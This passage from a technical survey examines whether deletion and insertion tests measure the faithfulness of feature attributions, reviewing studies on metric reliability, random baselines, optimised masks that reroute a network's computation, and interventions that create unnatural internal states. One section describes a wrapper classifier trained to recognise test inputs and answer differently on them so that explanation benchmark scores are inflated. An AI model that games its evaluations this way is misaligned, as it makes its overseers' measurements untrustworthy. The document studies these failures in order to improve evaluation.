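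The two experiments used different models with different training. Also, a planted word determines the label by itself, while an ordinary review contains many weak clues, some of which count against the verdict. Because of these differences, the reversal doesn't prove the masking test wrong. It is still a reason not to choose a method for finding shortcuts by its score on such a test.

### Agreement between tests and between images

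Researchers can check whether a test's results are consistent even when they don't know the right answer. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed this approach from psychological testing. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. They argue that a test must be reliable to be valid, although reliability doesn't guarantee validity.

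They trained one network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and applied four attribution methods and an edge detector to all 10,000 test images. They used three measures. Two were versions of AOPC, one replacing the most relevant pixels first and the other replacing the least relevant first. The third, called faithfulness, is the correlation between each pixel's score and the change in output when that pixel alone is replaced. They left out ROAR, which cannot score the attribution for a single image.

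To see whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from image to image, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often treat values below about 0.65 as unreliable. The AOPC figures below are for 100 replaced pixels.

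| Measure | Replaced with the average colour | Replaced with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Even the highest value is well below 0.65, and it drops to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. The measure may not be the cause of a low alpha. One attribution method may be more faithful for frogs and another for ships, and a perfect test would then also rank them differently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of the network, the attribution methods and the measures. But the low values do mean that the average ranking over a data set is a poor guide to which attribution to trust for the next image.

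The edge detector provides stronger evidence because it doesn't use the network at all, so its answer is known to be wrong. Yet it was one of the two best performers when the least relevant pixels were removed first. The order of the four real methods also reversed between the two versions of AOPC. Tomsett and colleagues think the edge detector did well because it gives low scores to large areas of even colour, which contain little that helps the classifier. A test that ranks it above methods that use the network cannot be a reliable guide to faithfulness, at least for this network and these replacement values.

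The two versions of AOPC were also positively correlated across images, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. This probably means they disagreed, because a high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels are replaced first and bad when the least relevant are. Images that gave a method a good result on one version therefore tended to give it a bad result on the other. A likely reason is that the network's confidence falls easily on some images, whichever pixels the tester replaces.

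### Real attributions against random ones

A random attribution is another known wrong answer, and it is available for any model. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, use it to measure what they call diagnosticity. If u is a more faithful attribution than v, the diagnosticity of a test F is the probability that F agrees:

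$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v \mid u\succ v).$$

In each pair, u was an attribution from LIME, leave-one-out, or a version of the gradient or Integrated Gradients, and v gave each word a random score. There were 8,000 such pairs for each of three text collections and two models, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN). The table shows how often each test ranked the real attribution above the random one, averaged over the three collections.

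| Test | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity: scores track the output as words return | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation of scores with the effects of single deletions | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words to delete before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The low figures in the last row mostly come from ties. Deleting one word rarely changes the predicted class, so both attributions usually score zero, and a tie counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are also quick to compute.

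The test ranked the real attribution above the random one about three times in four, which is better than chance but modest for an easy task. People normally use these tests to choose between two real methods, which is harder than telling either from random numbers. The remaining quarter is hard to interpret because some of the real attributions may have been poor, in which case the test could have been right to rank the random one higher.

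Chan and colleagues prove that their estimate is accurate to within ε if the real attribution in each pair is more faithful than the random one with a probability above 1 − ε. They don't measure ε but argue that it should be small because the real methods use the model. Ju and colleagues' charge of circularity also applies to this design. Leave-one-out and LIME both work by removing words, so removal tests are inherently biased toward rating them above random scores. Chan and colleagues suggest repeating the study with a transparent model, such as linear regression, whose correct attribution is known.

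The result also depends heavily on the setup. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of only 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency. Modified versions that take account of the attribution scores reached 0.529 and 0.462, which are better but still close to one half.

### The same answer for different reasons

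In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replace the random explanation with one that is wrong for a specific reason. This gives them better grounds than Chan and colleagues had for believing that one explanation is more faithful than the other. However, they study explanations that language models write in words, not feature attributions, so their results don't directly apply to the tests discussed so far.

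The researchers make two versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both versions answer no, because one has been told that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second, so a good test should score it higher for the first. In the main experiments, the researchers create the versions by adding statements to the model's prompt.

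The evaluation covers seven tests on four tasks. Two of the tests resemble deletion, but they remove parts of the model's written reasoning instead of its input. Filler Tokens replaces the reasoning with dots, and Early Answering cuts it short. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, and a change in the answer counts against its faithfulness. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words mattered to the answer and to the explanation. The table shows how often each test scored the faithful explanation higher, for two tasks and two models. A random choice would score 0.50.

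| Test | Facts, Qwen 2.5 | Facts, Gemma 2 | Counting, Qwen 2.5 | Counting, Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Early Answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |

No test beat chance for both models on all four tasks. Filler Tokens was the best test of facts for Qwen but the worst of these four tests for Gemma, where it usually scored the unfaithful explanation higher. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the shortened reasoning in Early Answering may be off-distribution, so that the model reacts to the strange text itself. Critics make the same complaint about deletion tests.

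Ties affected the scores here too. When Filler Tokens recorded only whether the answer changed, its score for Qwen on facts fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Measuring the size of the change gave better results for all four tests that alter the written reasoning.

The known answer is reliable only if the editing worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. The models nearly always did for facts, but less than half the time for analogies between cities and countries. Poor scores on the analogy task may therefore be due to failed edits rather than flaws in the tests.

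### From built models to ordinary ones

Defenders of removal tests can object that nobody uses a network like the one in *AttributionLab*. Zhang and colleagues accept that it doesn't fully resemble a trained network, and their extra channels are only a guess at how trained networks respond to unfamiliar inputs. In early trials, Tomsett and colleagues worked out the right attributions for some very simple models, but they couldn't tell from the results what happened with more complex models and data.

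The reply is that a test recommended for image classifiers in general should work on a simple one. Zhang and colleagues formalize this argument for attribution methods. If a method fails on one model of some kind, it is not faithful for every model of that kind, while success on one model proves little about the others. The same logic applies to tests, so if a test gives the wrong answer on a network whose every weight is known, its users need some other reason to trust it on a network that nobody understands.

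This reply refutes the general claim, but it doesn't show how often the test fails on ordinary networks. A narrower claim could still be true, that deletion works when the network treats the replacement value as absent. The hand-built colour counter has such a value, the exact grey of its background. No one knows of an equivalent colour for an ordinary classifier of photographs. Madsen and colleagues' training on masked texts can be seen as a way to create such a value for language models.

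With planted clues, researchers can use ordinary networks trained in the ordinary way, but they know the right answer only for the planted feature. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before interpreting the real model, developers train another that is certain to use a known feature and check whether their chosen method finds it. They also recommend that researchers calibrate new measures for judging attributions against known answers before using them.

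A developer could check a removal test by planting a clue in their own data, training a network of the intended design, and seeing whether the test gives a higher score to an attribution that marks the clue than to one that marks something else. The clue should resemble the ones the developer is worried about. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, an attribution method that found single-word clues perfectly could miss most of a two-word clue, and a removal test's performance might vary just as much with the kind of clue.

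## High scores without the original computation

Defenders of removal tests assume that a model's response to an altered input reflects how it processed the original. Two groups of researchers tested this assumption by raising the scores as high as they could. One group changed how a classifier responds to texts with missing words, and the other searched for the masks that raise an insertion curve most.

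### A classifier that recognises the test

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a wrapper around an ordinary text classifier. For each text, they treated the 10% of words with the highest attribution scores as the explanation. They then trained a second network, the case detector, to recognise which of three kinds of text it was reading, and the wrapper responded accordingly:

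- For a complete text, it returns the original classifier's answer.
- For the top-ranked words alone, it gives the predicted label a probability of 1.
- For a text without its top-ranked words, it gives that label a probability of 0.

Let c be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label on the complete text. With a perfect detector, comprehensiveness is c − 0 and sufficiency is c − 1. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is therefore 1, the highest possible value of the combined score that Zhou and Shah optimised. Any choice of words gives this score, as long as the detector can recognise them.

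The table shows results for BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions. Higher is better in every column.

| Attribution | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Combined score, original | Combined score, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

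Random scores with the wrapper did far better than any real method without it. This was also true on the other four data sets, although the film-review figures for random scores are identical to those for BoolQ, probably because of a copying error. The detector recognised 99% of complete texts on average, so the wrapped classifier nearly always gave its usual answer.

The original and wrapped classifiers therefore process a complete text in the same way, and Hsia and colleagues used the same attributions for both. If an attribution accurately describes that processing in one classifier, it does so in the other. The difference in scores comes entirely from how the two respond to texts with missing words. (This assumes that the attribution method examines the classifier inside the wrapper. LIME also works by removing words, so running it on the whole wrapped system could change its attributions.)

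Hsia and colleagues trained a new detector for each combination of classifier and attribution method, so their high scores come from different systems. The result therefore doesn't show that a deletion test misranks attribution methods on one fixed, ordinary classifier. The test's weakness matters most when a benchmark compares explanations from different models, because a developer can then raise a score by changing the model. Hsia and colleagues also acknowledge that their detector might fail if the altered texts looked like ordinary ones.

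Hsia and colleagues found a different weakness in EVAL-X, the test that uses a stand-in model trained on randomly masked inputs. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced it to catch highlights that only encode the model's prediction, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". For each film review, Hsia and colleagues highlighted the words most typical, in the training data, of the label the classifier had predicted. From ten such words, the stand-in was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on complete reviews. Longer highlights closed the gap. They counted highlights as detected only if accuracy dropped by more than 10%, so EVAL-X did not flag these.

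Any classifier that predicted the same label would get the same highlights, whichever words it had used, so EVAL-X rewards informativeness here, not reliance.

### Optimising the insertion curve

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, kept the classifier fixed and optimised the attribution. They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An attribution has output faithfulness if adding or removing the features it ranks highly controls the prediction. It has internal faithfulness if that control also depends on the internal computation that produced the prediction for the unaltered image. This is close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. Zhang and McMillan use the term pathway rerouting for cases where an altered image gets the same prediction through a different internal computation.

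Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches for masks that keep a chosen share of an image and make the network as confident as possible. For a share q of the image to be replaced, it minimises

$$L(\alpha)=-f_y\big(\alpha\odot x+(1-\alpha)\odot R\big)+\beta\,\Big|\sum_{p}\alpha_p-(1-q)n\Big|.$$

Here $f_y$ is the network's raw score for the predicted class, x is the image, R is a plain colour and n is the number of pixels. $\alpha_p$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of pixel p remains. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term rewards a high score, and the second penalises keeping too much or too little of the image. EQO does this for five values of q, from 10% to 90%, with each smaller mask inside the next larger one. The attribution is the average of the five masks.

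Zhang and McMillan tested internal faithfulness by switching off channels in the network. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears across the image. The last feature block has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50.

1. Give the network the unaltered image, and set to zero the channel whose removal most lowers the probability of the predicted class.
2. Keep adding channels in this way until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less. Call the resulting set S.
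3. Repeat the insertion test with the channels in S switched off throughout, and divide the new area under the curve by the old one:

$$\rho=\frac{A_{-S}}{A}.$$

A ρ of 0.4 means 40% of the insertion score remains without the channels that supported the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan used the same S for every attribution of an image. The table gives their results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs. FG-VCE had the best insertion scores of the 11 existing methods they tested.

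| Method | VGG16: insertion | VGG16: ρ | ResNet50: insertion | ResNet50: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.335 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| FG-VCE | 0.487 | 0.418 | 0.566 | 0.457 |
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |

Unconstrained EQO had by far the best insertion scores and kept about 80% of each score, while the existing methods kept between 34% and 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels in VGG16 left every method's scores almost unchanged (ρ around 0.995), so the number of missing channels doesn't explain the drops in score. EQO also had the highest ρ at all nine combinations of three layers and three stopping points tested on VGG16.

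In a separate test, Zhang and McMillan started from a completely black image and used EQO to make the network predict each ImageNet category in turn, except the one it already predicted for that image. EQO succeeded for 94.7% of the categories on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet50. A black image contains no evidence for these categories, but EQO can blend it with another plain colour by a different amount at each pixel, so the mask itself can form a pattern that the network recognises.

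Zhang and McMillan's own results show that a test based only on outputs can at least give a warning of rerouting, although they say such tests cannot detect it. The black-image test uses only the network's output, and EQO had the worst deletion scores of any method on ImageNet, at 0.185 for VGG16 and 0.207 for ResNet50, compared with 0.102 and 0.139 for Grad-CAM. However, subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score would have hidden the warning, because EQO still comes first on both networks by that measure.

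### Keeping the search near the original computation

Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, changes the search but not the network's weights. At each step, the strict version blocks any part of the update that would push an internal value further from its value on the unaltered image. A looser version blocks only increases in units that were inactive on that image.

| EQO version | VGG16: insertion | VGG16: ρ | ResNet50: insertion | ResNet50: ρ |
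|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| Looser ClipGrad | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.458 |

Both versions brought ρ down to about the level of existing methods and cut the success rate on black images to 0.1%. They still had better insertion scores than FG-VCE, but lost most of EQO's lead. The looser version kept about a third of the lead on VGG16 and a fifth on ResNet50. Much of the lead therefore depended on internal changes that ClipGrad blocks.

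A third version blocks only decreases below the original values. Its ρ on VGG16 was an ordinary 0.424, but it made the network predict 95.2% of the requested categories from a black image. A search can therefore have an acceptable ρ and still create evidence that isn't in the image.

### Rho as a removal test

Switching off channels is a deletion test inside the network, and it has some of the same problems. As with the OR function, it can miss channels the network is using if other channels are enough to support the prediction.

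Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network chooses between two classes according to a margin, the difference between their raw scores. On the unaltered image, the channels in S contribute 3 to the margin and the others contribute nothing. The probability of the predicted class is 0.95, and removing S lowers it to about 0.5. On an optimised image, S contributes 6 and the other channels contribute 4. The probability is almost 1, and removing S lowers it only to 0.98. The drop is much smaller, even though S contributes more to the margin than all the other channels combined and twice as much as it did on the unaltered image.

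A high ρ therefore shows that other channels are enough to support the prediction, but not that the original channels have stopped contributing. EQO may be especially prone to this because it maximises the raw score, while ρ uses probabilities, which hardly change once the network is very confident.

Zhang and McMillan also compared the network's internal values on altered and unaltered images. On VGG16, the mean squared difference was 3.62 for EQO and at most 1.17 for the existing methods. EQO therefore changes the internal values much more, but a large change doesn't by itself mean that the network is using a different computation. Cosine similarity compares the direction of the internal values and ignores their size. By that measure, Integrated Gradients changed them even more than EQO did, yet its ρ was ordinary.

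The replacement rule matters inside the network too. Zhang and McMillan set channels to zero and acknowledge that this can create unnatural internal states. When they used average values instead, some ratios rose above 1, which they found hard to interpret.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how an unnatural state can mislead a researcher. They built a small circuit in which natural examples of class A activate either the first or the second of three units. They then shifted the internal values of class B examples by the average difference between the classes. The circuit switched its answer to A, as intended, but for one of the two class B examples, the switch came entirely from the third unit, which no natural example activates. A test that switches off channels could likewise activate a substitute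 mechanism that played no part in the original prediction, which would make ρ too high.

The method also worked less well on DeiT-Small, an image classifier that divides pictures into patches. There, Zhang and McMillan masked the patches that supported the original prediction, rather than switching off channels. The ratio was 0.453 for unconstrained EQO, slightly lower than the 0.462 and 0.467 for two existing methods. The black-image test did expose EQO on this network, with a success rate of 99.5%.

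### From optimised attributions to ordinary ones

EQO was designed to get a high insertion score by any means, whereas Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients were not. By design, turning off the channels in S leaves the unaltered image with at most half of its original probability. The ratios for the existing methods are slightly below half, between 0.34 and 0.46. On this measure, the partial images in their insertion tests depend on the original channels about as much as the whole image does. Zhang and McMillan set no threshold for faithfulness and say that their measures rank methods rather than certify them. Still, these figures provide no evidence that ordinary attributions get their insertion scores through rerouting.

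Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found a similar contrast in language models. They added hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they knew when a change to the model's internal state worked through one of them. They used an optimiser to find changes that would switch a pronoun between "he" and "she". With the kinds of pathway that pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of the successful changes worked mainly through the added pathways.

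In unmodified models, this kind of abnormal activity appeared in at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions for any model and task. The exception was an optimiser barred from the most obvious directions, which produced such activity in about 30% of its successes on a verb-agreement task in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The low rates are limited evidence, though, because the check can miss pathways that keep every unit within its normal range. When Liu and Chen planted such pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on them.

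These experiments don't involve feature attributions, but they support treating optimised and ordinary methods differently. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) argues more generally that a score may be valid for existing methods but stop being valid once researchers design new methods to maximise it. A good insertion score is weaker evidence for a method trained on insertion than for one that never used the test.

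Researchers already use such methods. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains attributions directly on deletion and insertion, as Møller and colleagues do with Ra-NEM. Møller and colleagues also checked that Ra-NEM's maps changed when they randomised the classifier's weights. The average rank correlation between the old and new maps was only 0.051, which shows that the maps depend on the trained network. But a rerouted prediction also depends on the network's weights, so an attribution that exploited one could pass the same check. Their other measures don't examine the internal computation either. Ra-NEM has less freedom than EQO in one respect, since it keeps or replaces each pixel completely and cannot draw with partial blends. It is not known whether this restriction is enough to prevent rerouting.

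### When the internal route matters

Someone who defines faithfulness by behaviour could accept all of these results and deny that they reveal a fault. The EQO ranking correctly identifies pixels that make the network confident when restored in that order. Liu and Chen similarly allow that an unnatural internal route may be acceptable if the claim is only that an intervention can control the output. The route may not matter to a researcher studying how to manipulate a classifier.

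An insertion score alone can't establish the different claim that these pixels produced the original prediction. Even if we define faithfulness by the network's behaviour, EQO does badly if an explanation should identify the pixels the prediction depends on. Removing EQO's top-ranked pixels first leaves the network more confident, on average, than removing Grad-CAM's top-ranked pixels first.
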